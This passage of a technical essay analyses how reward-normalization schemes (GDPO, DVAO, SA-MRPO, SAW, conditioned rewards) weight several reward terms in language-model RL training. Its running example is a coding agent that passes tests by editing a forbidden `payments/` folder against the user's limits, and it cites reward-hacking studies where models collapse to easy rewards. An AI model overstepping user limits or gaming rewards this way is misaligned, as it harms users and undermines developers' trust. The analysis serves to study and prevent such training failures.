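| Longest response allowed in training | 8,000 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
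| Prompts per batch | 512 | 128 |
| Responses per prompt | 16 | 16 |
| Training steps | 500 | 500 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Groups with no variation | discarded | no filter described |

Three of these differences could matter. Liu and colleagues' models started with many overlong responses for the length reward to correct. Their training also discarded groups with no variation, so those groups could not inflate the other advantages. Jiang and colleagues describe no such filter, and their smaller batches give a noisier estimate of the standard deviation. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so a difference in the code could also be responsible.

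The same paper's tool-calling results make a general fault in the batch step less likely. Jiang and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models to call tools correctly and in the required format. The 7B model reached an average accuracy of 60.13% with GDPO. With per-term normalization but no batch step, it reached only 44.25%, below the untrained model's 47.83%. For the 3B model, the two methods were within a point of each other. Jiang and colleagues give one result per setting and no variation across random seeds, so a single unlucky run could explain the tool-calling failure. But both mathematics runs collapsed, which suggests a cause in that setup.

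Other teams have trained with GDPO without seeing a collapse. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on correctness and length. This model is the closest match to those that collapsed, because only about 2% of its responses exceeded 4,000 tokens before training. With GDPO, its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 9.8% to 26.4%. But the length reward was different. It fell gradually with every additional token, so it was not already satisfied. In a separate test, the team trained a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 with three random seeds. GDPO raised its correctness on held-out problems from 0.327 to 0.448, with a standard deviation of 0.005 across seeds.

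He and colleagues also found no collapse when they trained models to call tools. GDPO was 1.3 points more accurate than joint normalization for a 1.5B model and 0.7 points less accurate for a 3B model. The published evidence therefore shows GDPO failing in one setup, and neither the stretching nor the batch step alone explains that failure.

### DVAO restores the mix of joint normalization

Jiang and colleagues designed DVAO (Dynamic Variance-adaptive Advantage Optimization) to give terms with a larger spread more weight. It starts from per-term normalization and replaces each nominal weight with

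$$\tilde w_k=\frac{w_k s_k}{\sum_l w_l s_l}$$

The formula multiplies each standardized term by its own spread, which cancels the division by that spread:

$$A_i^{\text{DVAO}}=\sum_k \tilde w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\bar r_k}{s_k}=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,i}-\bar r_k)}{\sum_l w_l s_l}$$

The numerator is the weighted sum of the rewards minus its group mean, exactly as in joint normalization. Only the divisor differs, so

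$$A_i^{\text{DVAO}}=\frac{s_R}{\sum_l w_l s_l}\,A_i^{\text{joint}}$$

Jiang and colleagues use this relation to prove that DVAO's advantages are never larger in magnitude than those of joint normalization. It also implies that, within a group, the two methods mix the terms in the same proportions and rank the responses in the same order. In the group of four web-shop attempts, the spread of the total is 0.5 and the weighted spreads add up to 0.93, so DVAO multiplies every joint advantage by 0.54. The advantage of attempt A, which edited `payments/`, goes from +0.2 to +0.11, and that of attempt C, which respected every limit, goes from −0.2 to −0.11, so DVAO still reinforces A and discourages C.

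DVAO changes how much each prompt counts. If two terms have equal weighted spreads and a correlation of $\rho$ within a prompt's group, DVAO scales that prompt's contribution by a factor of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. The factor is 1 when the terms agree perfectly, 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 0.22 at a correlation of −0.9. It is also 1 when only one term varies. Prompts on which finishing the task conflicts with following the user's instructions therefore contribute less to training, although the exchange rate between the two terms stays the same.

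Jiang and colleagues present another property as an advantage of DVAO over per-term normalization. The effect of a small change in one reward depends on how well the response does on all the terms together, which they call cross-objective regularization. Joint normalization has this property too. Differentiating its formula gives

$$\frac{\partial A_i^{\text{joint}}}{\partial r_{k,i}}=\frac{w_k}{s_R}\left(1-\frac1G-\frac{(A_i^{\text{joint}})^2}{G}\right)$$

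and the advantage in the brackets already combines all the terms.

In the mathematics runs, DVAO beat joint normalization by 3.2 points with the 4B model and 1.2 points with the 8B model, and both models kept more responses within the limit. In tool calling, it raised the 3B model's accuracy from 51.02% to 56.66% and its share of correctly formatted responses from 60.48% to 76.65%. It also did best when Jiang and colleagues varied the nominal weights. If these gains hold up, they must come from the smaller updates on prompts with conflicting terms, because nothing else in the advantage differs. Wang and colleagues found no clear benefit when they trained the DeepSeek model with DVAO. Correctness was 0.452 with DVAO and 0.448 with GDPO, but average benchmark accuracy was 40.0% with DVAO and 42.6% with GDPO. They had no matching run with joint normalization, because their GRPO baseline included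 a format reward and a KL penalty that the other methods lacked.

### Reducing the weight of nearly satisfied terms

Wang and colleagues address the suspected weakness more directly. Their method, SA-MRPO, keeps per-term normalization but reduces a term's weight as its average reward approaches the maximum. It computes

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,(1-q_k)^{\gamma}\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\bar r_k}{s_k},\qquad q_k=\frac{m_k-r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max}-r_k^{\min}}$$

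where $m_k$ is the term's average over the whole batch and $r_k^{\min}$ and $r_k^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible rewards. The saturation $q_k$ is 0 if every response gets the lowest reward and 1 if every response gets the highest. GDPO's batch step follows. The exponent $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction, and $\gamma=0$ gives ordinary GDPO.

The correction can turn a reinforced response into a discouraged one. Suppose two terms have equal nominal weights, and a response has a standardized score of +1.5 on the term with 10% of its range left and −1 on the term with 50% left. GDPO gives the response +0.5 before the batch step. Wang and colleagues prove that the sign flips at exactly one value of the exponent $\gamma$, here $\ln 1.5/\ln 5\approx0.25$. With any larger $\gamma$, training makes the response less likely.

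SAW (Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting), by He and colleagues, instead measures saturation with the coefficient of variation, which is a term's standard deviation divided by its mean, both taken over the batch. It gives each term a weight proportional to that ratio. For a 0-or-1 reward that a share $p$ of responses earns, the ratio is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, so it shrinks as more responses earn the reward. A developer can apply the weights to the raw rewards before joint normalization or to the standardized terms.

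The next table compares the schemes by the advantage gap between satisfying and missing a 0-or-1 criterion. It assumes a nominal weight of 1 and that the same share of responses satisfies the criterion in the group as in the whole batch. Each row omits a factor common to all terms, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Scheme | 1 of 16 satisfy it | 8 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
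| Joint normalization or DVAO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Per-term normalization | 4.13 | 2.00 | 4.13 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma=0.5$ | 4.00 | 1.41 | 1.03 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma=1$ | 3.87 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| SAW with joint normalization | 3.87 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| SAW with per-term normalization | 16.00 | 2.00 | 1.07 |

For SA-MRPO, the gap is $(1-p)^{\gamma-1/2}/\sqrt p$, so setting $\gamma = 1/2$ cancels the stretching of a nearly satisfied term. With a larger $\gamma$, the gap shrinks towards zero as violations disappear. Both SAW and SA-MRPO leave a large gap for rare successes, because a term that few responses satisfy still has room to improve.

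In the web shop, this favours finishing the task whenever most attempts respect the user's limits. In the earlier example group, half of the attempts pass the tests and one in 16 edits `payments/`, with weights of 1 for the tests and 0.5 for the breach. The penalty for a breach is half that for a failed test under joint normalization and slightly larger than that for a failed test under per-term normalization. Under SA-MRPO with $\gamma=1$, it is only 13% of the penalty for a failed test. The breach penalty regains weight if breaches become common, so training might settle at a low but lasting rate of breaches. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not constrain the model to preserve objectives it has already learned.

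A judge's scoring habits can also look like saturation. If a lenient judge rates almost everything near the top of its scale, both methods reduce the intent term's weight as if the user's instructions were nearly satisfied, even if the responses overstep the user's limits. With a strict judge that rarely scores above the middle of its scale, the term keeps more weight for the same responses. SAW also needs a constant added to terms that can be zero or negative before it divides by the mean, and He and colleagues note that this constant changes the ratio.

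### What the saturation-aware runs gained and gave up

Wang and colleagues compared seven methods on the DeepSeek model, and the table below shows five of them. All five used a correctness reward and a length reward that falls from 1 at 1,024 tokens to 0 at 2,048. One method, GD²PO, filters out responses whose reward terms conflict. The rewards come from held-out problems, and the benchmark accuracy is the average over four other sets of mathematics problems, with standard deviations across two or three training seeds.

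| Training | Correctness reward | Length reward | Benchmark accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.327 | 0.419 | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 | 42.6 ± 1.0% | 487 |
| DVAO | 0.452 | 0.996 | 40.0 ± 2.2% | 508 |
| GD²PO | 0.430 | 0.996 | 39.5 ± 0.8% | 478 |
| SAW | 0.510 | 0.927 | 47.4 ± 1.7% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, $\gamma=0.75$ | 0.533 | 0.923 | 49.9 ± 2.1% | 856 |

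GDPO raised the length reward to 0.997 and shortened responses to less than half the length that would still have earned the full reward. SAW and SA-MRPO had about 7% less length reward than GDPO but scored 6 to 9 points higher on correctness. This fits the suspected weakness, since GDPO kept shortening responses long after there was little length reward left to gain. On the benchmarks, though, only SA-MRPO beat the untrained model, by about one standard deviation, while using far fewer tokens.

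Raising $\gamma$ from 0.25 to 1 increased correctness from 0.476 to 0.540 and lowered the length reward from 0.986 to 0.899, so the exponent behaves much like a weight on correctness relative to length. A GDPO run with a smaller fixed weight on length would show whether adapting the weight during training helps, but Wang and colleagues report no such run.

In single-run comparisons with GDPO, SA-MRPO showed a similar trade-off. With two or three rewards, it was more accurate in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, by up to 5 points, but had more overlong responses in ten. On three of four coding benchmarks, its test pass rate was 0.6 to 2.3 points higher than GDPO's, but its share of programs with errors was also higher on two of those three and equal on the other. On the fourth, it did worse on both measures.

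SAW produced small gains in He and colleagues' own tests. Adding it to joint normalization or GDPO raised tool-calling accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 points. On summarization, where quality and conciseness were each scored out of 10, it raised the total from 18.20 to 18.80 with joint normalization and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. The same Gemini model gave these scores in training and evaluation, so the improvement may partly reflect better adaptation to that judge.

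Noise in a reward can distort all of these weights, because it can increase a term's spread and lower its average. Wang and colleagues tested this by setting the length reward to zero for a random share of responses to mathematics problems. At a share of 10%, correctness changed by at most 0.4 points. At 30%, it fell by 10.2 points under DVAO (roughly the entire gain from training), 5.9 under GDPO, 2.3 under SAW, and 2.1 or 2.7 under SA-MRPO, depending on the exponent. DVAO's loss fits its formula, which lets a term's influence grow with its spread. If almost every response would otherwise earn the full length reward, zeroing 30% of them creates a spread of about 0.46. Each result comes from one run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

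### Learned weights, schedules and filters

Some methods learn the weights from gradients instead of reward statistics. He and colleagues used one such method, proposed by Lu and colleagues in 2025, as a baseline. It computes a separate gradient for each term and raises the weight of terms whose gradients point in the same direction as the overall update. A term that conflicts with most of the others should therefore lose weight, which would be a problem for an intent term that opposes both the tests and a bonus for short answers. In the tool-calling and summarization experiments, the learned weights did about as well as SAW, but they made each training step take 2.6 to 2.9 times as long, while SAW added less than 3% to the step time.

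A schedule changes the weights according to the training step. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, train a model to summarize an image as a list of objects and relations and then answer a question from that list alone. They compute one GDPO advantage for answering with the image and another for answering from the list. During warm-up, the weight on the list-based advantage rises linearly from 0 to 1 while the other weight falls from 1 to 0. This lets the model learn to write a usable list before training pushes it to keep the list short. GDPO gave about 2% higher accuracy on average than GRPO, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of the schedule. With a schedule, the developer must also predict when the model will be ready for the next goal. Constraint methods avoid the need for that prediction by raising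 a term's weight whenever the model misses a set target.

*GD²PO* (2026) discards responses whose per-term advantages disagree severely, then reduces the updates on prompts where such responses dominate. In Wang and colleagues' test, it scored slightly below GDPO on both correctness and benchmark accuracy. For a coding agent, a strict filter could remove both the attempt that passes the tests by editing `payments/` and the one that fails them while respecting the user's limits, even though those two attempts provide the most direct evidence about which goal should take priority.

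## Why do weight sweeps give erratic results?

A weight sweep trains the same model several times, each time with a different weight on one term, and plots the results. One axis might show accuracy and the other the share of answers within a length limit. The best points form the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. Several published sweeps look quite different from the smooth curve we would expect if changing the weight shifted this trade-off gradually. Such a curve would let the developer pick the balance that suits the user.

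### Two sweeps on language models

Liu and colleagues, who proposed GDPO, ran a sweep on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model in their mathematics setup, keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on length in steps. Each cell gives accuracy and the share of responses longer than 4,000 tokens.

| Length weight | AIME, joint normalization | AIME, GDPO | Five benchmarks, joint normalization | Five benchmarks, GDPO |
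|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.4% / 85.6% | 55.4% / 85.6% | 68.0% / 54.2% | 68.0% / 54.2% |
| 1 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 68.3% / 0.9% | 68.8% / 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 67.8% / 1.0% | 68.7% / 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 68.7% / 0.9% | 68.6% / 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 68.8% / 2.1% | 69.3% / 1.6% |

Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.5 barely increased the share of answers over the length limit. On AIME, the share even fell between 0.75 and 0.5 under both methods, when it should have risen. The AIME test has 480 responses (30 problems with 16 answers each), so the shares under joint normalization correspond to only about 10, 12 and 11 long answers at weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect, and even then about 95% of answers stayed within the limit.

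AIME accuracy under joint normalization rose at every step, but by only about a third of a problem. On the five-benchmark average, GDPO with a weight of 1 was slightly better on both measures than GDPO with a weight of 0.75 or 0.5. Those last two models are therefore off the frontier, and the sweep doesn't show what a developer would gain by lowering the weight that far.

Jiang and colleagues varied the weight on accuracy from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.2 and gave the remainder to the length or format reward, using the smaller model from each of their mathematics and tool-calling experiments. They report that joint normalization soon stopped improving, per-term normalization was severely unstable, GDPO fluctuated without a clear pattern, and their own method, DVAO, had the best curve. They plot the curves but don't give a table of values or show variation across seeds. Since DVAO and joint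 normalization mix the terms in the same proportions within a group, the gap between their curves must come from how much each prompt counts, or from chance.

### More weight, worse result

A sweep from engineering shows a sharper reversal. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, trained a controller for a hybrid vehicle with a method derived from GRPO. A drive lasts 3,605 steps and counts as feasible only if the battery's charge ends within 0.002 of a target of 0.55. The reward subtracts running costs and a penalty for missing the target. The penalty's weight adapts during training but stayed near its cap, so changing the cap effectively changes the weight.

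Over the last fifth of training, 39.8% of drives were feasible at a cap of 100, 79.7% at 350, and 49.2% at 1,000. Rownak and colleagues explain that a small penalty gives the controller too little information about the target, while a large one makes the gradient too variable. All these runs used one seed.

The best value of one weight also depended on a second weight, which rewards drives for ending close to the middle of the permitted band. With a cap of 300, raising the second weight from 0.01 to 0.10 increased feasibility from 51.1% to 75.0%. With a cap of 1,000, the same change lowered feasibility from 58.1% to 49.2%. A developer who sweeps one weight at a time could therefore conclude that the second weight helps or hurts, depending on the value of the first.

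Language models show similar reversals. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to produce process models, which are formal descriptions of a workflow. A reward with 60% of its weight on correct syntax led to a syntax score of 0.662, versus 0.926 under another mix, because training had settled on a narrow set of similar outputs, most of which broke the syntax rules. In *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy was 41.7% with a format weight of 0 and 48.5% with a weight of 0.5, but it peaked between the two. A little format reward helps because correct answers are rare at first and give the model little to learn from. Too much lets the model earn reward for simple code that runs but doesn't solve the problem. Up to the best setting, raising the format weight doesn't reduce accuracy,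 so that part of the sweep doesn't show a trade-off.

### Easy rewards and thresholds

Liu and colleagues attribute their result to unequal difficulty, since a model can learn to shorten its answers much faster than it can learn to solve harder problems. A short calculation shows how this makes a sweep flat in one range of weights and steep in another. Suppose going over the length limit raises the chance of a correct answer by $\delta$. With a weight of 1 on correctness and $w$ on length, an answer over the limit has the higher expected reward only if $\delta>w$.

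On AIME, joint normalization with equal weights removed nearly all long answers but lowered accuracy by only about five points, so $\delta$ is probably small for most problems and above 0.5 for very few. Weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 would then all favour the short answer on nearly every problem. A weight of 0.25 would favour the long answer on problems where $\delta$ is above 0.25.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, study the same problem in a simplified model with two 0-or-1 rewards. One way of responding always earns the easy reward. The other aims at the main task. Apart from the cases in which either way would earn both rewards, it earns the main one with probability $\rho$ and otherwise nothing. Aiming at the main task then has the higher expected reward only if

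$$\frac{w_{\text{main}}}{w_{\text{easy}}}>\frac1\rho$$

The ratio must exceed 1.1 for a prompt with $\rho=0.9$ and 4 for one with $\rho=0.25$, so no single pair of weights suits every prompt. At equal weights, the easy reward dominates whenever $\rho$ is below 1. Li and colleagues prove that averaged GRPO updates then converge to the easy behaviour, even if the model starts out favouring the main task. The proof assumes three possible actions and omits clipping and the KL penalty.

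Their experiments with Qwen and Llama models are consistent with this. In one example, a small model trained only on correctness needed 205 tokens to find a remainder. After training with an added reward for answers under 200 tokens, it wrote eight tokens and got the answer wrong, although a correct solution only slightly shorter than the original would have earned both rewards. Lowering the weight on the easy reward delayed this kind of collapse but didn't prevent it, possibly because $\rho$ isn't constant. A model that has begun to guess solves fewer problems, which raises the ratio it would need in order to recover.

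In the GDPO setup, the sweep gave much more regular results when only correct answers could earn the length reward. This also suggests that the length reward caused much of the erratic behavior because it was easy to earn.

### The same cut has different effects in different groups

Joint normalization can also make results insensitive to a term's weight, because the weight cancels out in groups where no other term varies. The next table shows how much worse an over-long answer does than an otherwise equal short one, in groups of 16 with two over-long answers each. In the group with eight correct answers, one of the over-long answers is correct.

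| Normalization and group | Length weight 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, all 16 correct | 3.02 | 3.02 | 3.02 |
| Joint, 8 correct | 1.67 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Per-term before any batch step, either group | 3.02 | 1.51 | 0.76 |

Under joint normalization, cutting the weight to a quarter has no effect on problems that the model always solves. For the web-shop agent, halving the penalty for editing `payments/` would still leave it at full strength on bugs that every attempt fixes, and would weaken it only where some attempts fail. On those harder bugs, editing the folder may be what makes the tests pass, so the cut would give finishing the task even more priority over the user's limit when the two conflict.

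The balance also shifts during training. In the GDPO runs, the length reward was close to its maximum after about 100 of 500 steps. If 2% of responses are too long, independently of one another, only 28% of groups of 16 contain at least one. If 0.2% are too long, only 3% do. The length weight has no effect in groups without an over-long response. Jiang and colleagues also saw the spread of the length reward shrink during training, most steeply with DVAO. The effective weight therefore changes during training even when the nominal weight is fixed, and how it changes depends on how soon the model learns to stay within the length limit.

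### Update size and random variation

A sweep can also change how far the model moves. With per-term normalization, two weights that add up to 1 and a correlation of $\rho_{12}$ between the terms, the advantages within a group have a spread of

$$\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2+2w_1w_2\rho_{12}}$$

When two uncorrelated terms each have a standard deviation of 1, moving their weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1 raises the standard deviation of their weighted sum from 0.71 to 0.91. At a correlation of −0.5, it rises from 0.50 to 0.85. The KL penalty stays outside the advantage, so the rewards have more influence relative to the penalty at the ends of the sweep than in the middle. A model trained at 0.9 may then differ from one trained at 0.5 because the terms have a different balance, because the model has moved further from its starting point, or both. Joint normalization and GDPO's batch step avoid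 this by fixing the size of the advantages. If developers don't divide by the standard deviation at all, raising any weight while the others stay fixed will usually increase the size of the updates.

Random variation between runs can produce irregular curves even without any of these effects. Rownak and colleagues trained four controllers at their chosen setting, changing only the random seed, and feasibility ranged from 66.9% to 84.0%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If other settings vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 9.6 points. The 40-point rise between caps of 100 and 350 and the 30-point fall after it are then unlikely to be chance. But the difference between 75.0% at a cap of 300 and 79.7% at 350 is too small to show which cap is better. Averaging four runs per setting would halve the standard deviation of the difference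 to 4.8 points. Liu and colleagues mention repeated runs only for tool calling, so the small differences in their length sweep could be chance.

### Trade-offs that a weighted sum cannot reach

Even with unlimited training and no noise, a weighted sum can miss a balance the developer wants. Suppose the web-shop agent can work in three ways, with these average scores.

| Way of working | Tests | Intent | Total at weights 0.4 and 0.6 | Total at 0.5 and 0.5 | Total at 0.6 and 0.4 |
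|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug at any cost | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Take no risks with the user's limits | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Compromise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Neither extreme beats the compromise on both scores, so the compromise is on the frontier of these three options. A developer who wants at least 0.4 on each score has to choose it. But at every pair of weights, one extreme or the other has a higher weighted total, because the compromise lies below the straight line between them. A frontier with such a dent is called non-convex. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023), citing Marler and Arora (2010), states that weighted sums can't accurately capture points in non-convex regions.

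In this example, a sweep would produce the careful agent whenever the weight on the tests is below 0.5 and the reckless one whenever it is above. In practice, the KL penalty softens the jump. For two responses with raw rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ and a KL coefficient $\beta$, ideal training multiplies the original odds of the first against the second by $e^{(R_1-R_2)/\beta}$. If we treat the two extremes as single responses with equal odds at the start, a weight of 0.55 on the tests gives the reckless one an advantage of 0.07 in total reward. The agent then chooses it 53% of the time with $\beta=0.5$, 80% of the time with $\beta=0.05$, and practically always with $\beta=0.001$. So the same five weights can produce a gentle curve in one setup and two clusters in another.

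A model can also alternate between the extremes. Using each half the time gives an average of 0.55 on both scores, which is better than the compromise. This fills the dent in the average scores, but each user still gets an attempt that either neglects the instructions or probably leaves the bug in place. *gTLO* (2022), a method for learning such compromises, distinguishes scoring the average outcome from averaging the scores of individual outcomes, which generally gives a different result under a non-linear rule.

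Chebyshev scoring, a non-linear rule, judges an outcome by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. If the ideal is 1 on both scores and the weights are equal, both extremes fall short by 0.8 and the compromise by 0.5, so the compromise wins. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource-allocation tasks, a smoothed version of this rule was the most robust option on strongly non-convex frontiers, though the method has to estimate the ideal point during training. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, describes several non-linear rules that looked sound in theory but failed in practice when combined with PPO.

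Non-convex frontiers occur in control problems. *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* (2009) found non-convex regions in the frontier of a test problem whose original authors had reported no difficulty with non-convexity. In a robot-learning task from *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2018), training with a fixed weighted sum failed completely, while randomly varied weights did about as well as a search for the whole frontier. The GDPO and DVAO sweeps don't establish whether language models also have non-convex frontiers. Showing that they do would require a model, trained some other way, whose results lie in a gap that no weights can reach.

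The 2009 paper also warns that evenly spaced weights often give very unevenly spaced trade-offs. Under joint normalization, for example, only the ratio of the two weights matters. In the five settings used by Jiang and colleagues, that ratio grows by a factor of 3.9 from the first to the second but by only 2.3 from the second to the third. Spacing the ratios by a constant factor makes it easier to see where the results change.

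### What a sweep has to hold fixed

*MedCaseAgent* (2026), a system that writes case reports on rare diseases, has a suitable basic design for a weight sweep. Every run used the same starting checkpoint, data, training budget, sampling settings and evaluation, and only the weights changed. The size of the updates relative to the KL penalty also needs to be held constant, either through normalization or by adjusting the penalty. Rownak and colleagues lost up to 47 percentage points of feasibility by training beyond 800 updates, so a sweep that stops every run at the same step may evaluate some settings at their peak and others after it.

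Totals from runs with different weights aren't comparable, so a developer also needs each term's unweighted score, the spread of that score within groups over the course of training, and the share of groups in which it varied at all. Repeated runs show how much two points in the sweep must differ for the difference to be meaningful. *When Rewards Disagree* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), for instance, averages all its own results over three seeds.

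Some sweeps barely change accuracy. *ProSR* (2026), a method for training models to reason about space in images, varied each of two minor weights from 0.05 to 0.20, and average accuracy stayed between 68.5 and 69.3. Over the same range, one diagnostic of the reasoning process (lower is better) varied between 0.0017 and 0.0186. Accuracy can therefore stay flat while the way the model arrives at its answers changes a lot, and for an intent term that change may be what the user notices.

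### Do chosen weights carry over?

Weights seem to transfer poorly between models. In the *Multi-Reward Hacking* experiments, a weight that was safe at one model size failed at another. The threshold $1/\rho$ makes this plausible, since the required ratio depends on the model's success rate on each prompt. The easy term may be safe at a higher weight with a stronger model, but may need a lower weight on a harder set of prompts.

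A different judge can change both a term's spread and the behaviour that earns a high score, and rescaling corrects only the spread. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports an experiment with a 72-billion-parameter model for text and images, trained on safety, human-values and general prompts with a separate reward model for each. A slight change to one reward model, with the same data and mixture, produced a markedly different model. So did a small change to the data with the original reward models. Each condition had only one trained model, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

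Group size also changes a weight's effect. Under per-term normalization with a weight of 1, a single offender's advantage is 2.31 lower than that of an otherwise equal response in a group of four, and 4.13 lower in a group of 16. If 2% of attempts edit `payments/`, about 8% of groups of four contain an offender, compared with 28% of groups of 16. With larger groups, the penalty is therefore heavier and affects a larger share of groups. Jiang and colleagues add that spreads estimated from four or fewer responses may be too noisy for setting weights. In the vehicle task, training worked best with 48 parallel drives and collapsed with 10.

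Changing the algorithm can reverse a weight's effect. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) trained models to write the arguments of tool calls in the correct language. Raising a token-level reward weight from 1 to 3 lowered language accuracy from 72.6 to 50.8 under PPO but raised it from 74.0 to 77.7 under GRPO. The paper's likely explanation is that PPO standardized advantages over a batch of very different prompts, while GRPO compared responses to the same prompt.

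A developer can carry over the value judgment behind a weight but needs to recalculate the coefficient from the new spreads. The developer then needs to do a few runs at higher and lower values to see whether the new model responds to the weight in the same way.

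## Can a priority be set without relying on fixed weights?

A developer can prioritize correctness over brevity without searching for reward weights that produce that priority. Some methods build the priority into the reward. Others set a target and adjust the weights during training until the model meets it.

### Paying one term only when another is met

Conditioning makes a term count only if a more important term has reached a threshold $t$:

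$$\tilde r_k=r_k\cdot\mathbf 1[\,r_l\ge t\,]$$

The last factor is 1 if $r_l$, the score on the more important term, reaches the threshold, and 0 if it doesn't.

In the GDPO experiments, Liu and colleagues applied this rule to the length reward of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. An answer of at most 4,000 tokens earned the length reward only if it was also correct. With equal weights, a short correct answer scores 2, a long correct answer 1 and any wrong answer 0. Without the condition, a short wrong answer would score the same as a long correct one.

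A correct answer now scores at least as high as a wrong one on both terms. It therefore gets a higher advantage for any positive weights, whether the algorithm normalizes the terms jointly or separately. The length weight only determines how much better a short correct answer does than a long correct one.

Each cell below gives accuracy and the share of answers over the limit, with both weights at 1.

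| Benchmark | Untrained | Joint, plain length reward | Joint, conditioned | GDPO, plain length reward | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| AMC | 82.9% / 57.2% | 83.8% / 0.6% | 82.9% / 8.6% | 84.0% / 0.3% | 85.9% / 3.8% |
| Olympiad | 58.2% / 60.6% | 60.2% / 1.1% | 59.1% / 10.3% | 59.7% / 0.4% | 60.8% / 6.2% |
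| MATH | 93.6% / 26.0% | 94.1% / 0.5% | 93.2% / 2.7% | 93.9% / 0.1% | 93.9% / 1.4% |
| Minerva | 49.8% / 41.8% | 53.2% / 0.2% | 53.2% / 2.5% | 53.8% / 0.1% | 53.4% / 1.0% |

With GDPO, conditioning raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model, while the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The AIME gain is less than one and a half of the test's 30 problems, and the average gain across the five benchmarks is about 1.5 points. With joint normalization, conditioning also led to many more over-long answers but did not change average accuracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that GDPO prioritizes correctness more effectively. This difference doesn't follow from the formulas, at least within a typical group. If half of 16 answers are correct and one of those is too long, either method penalizes the extra length half as much as a wrong answer. The difference may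 come from how much each prompt counts, or from chance.

Conditioning also made the length weight easier to use. Unlike in the unconditioned sweep, lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-long answers on MATH and AIME under both methods.

A short calculation suggests why. With the plain reward, a long answer pays off only if it raises the chance of success by more than the length weight $w$. With the conditioned reward, the ratio of the two chances matters instead. If $p_{\text{short}}$ and $p_{\text{long}}$ are the chances of a correct answer within and beyond the limit, the long answer has the higher expected reward when

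$$\frac{p_{\text{long}}}{p_{\text{short}}}>1+w$$

On a hard problem, a long answer might raise the chance of success from 10% to 30%. The plain reward favours the short answer at all four weights, because the difference of 0.2 is too small to justify a long one even at a weight of 0.25. The conditioned reward depends on the ratio instead, and a ratio of 3 is large enough to favour the long answer even at a weight of 1. On an easy problem, where a long answer raises the chance from 90% to 95%, both rewards favour the short answer at all four weights. The conditioned reward thus permits length mainly where it helps. This fits the table, in which AIME has the most over-long answers. As the weight falls, the conditioned reward favours long answers on more of the problems with ratios between 1.25 and 2.

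### The order of conditioning is the priority

For the web-shop agent, the developer has to decide which term depends on the other. Suppose the developer drops the separate penalty and tries two rewards on the same four attempts, with joint normalization. The first reward counts the judge's score only if the tests pass. The second always counts the judge's score, but counts passing the tests only if the attempt does not change `payments/`.

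| Attempt | Judge depends on tests: total | Advantage | Tests depend on `payments/`: total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fixes the bug, edits `payments/` | 1.6 | +0.94 | 0.6 | −0.53 |
| B: fixes the bug, leaves `payments/` alone | 1.7 | +1.06 | 1.7 | +1.58 |
| C: keeps to every limit, does not fix the bug | 0 | −1.00 | 0.9 | +0.05 |
| D: does not fix the bug, a large and messy change | 0 | −1.00 | 0.3 | −1.10 |

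All the nominal weights are 1 in both versions. Reversing the condition turns A from a strongly reinforced attempt into a discouraged one.

The table also shows that conditioning ignores differences between failed attempts. When the judge's score depends on the tests, C and D get the same advantage, although C respected the user's limits and D made a mess. If no attempt in a group passes, the group contributes nothing to training. Training can compare how well successful attempts followed the request only when a group has at least two of them. If 2% of attempts pass, independently of one another, that happens in only 4% of groups of 16. The agent would then learn almost nothing about respecting the user's limits when it works on the hardest bugs, where it may be most likely to break them.

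The problem is worse when the condition is unreliable. If a fault in the test environment causes a good attempt to fail, that attempt loses the reward for following the instructions as well as the reward for fixing the bug.

### Letting a graded score rank only within a verdict

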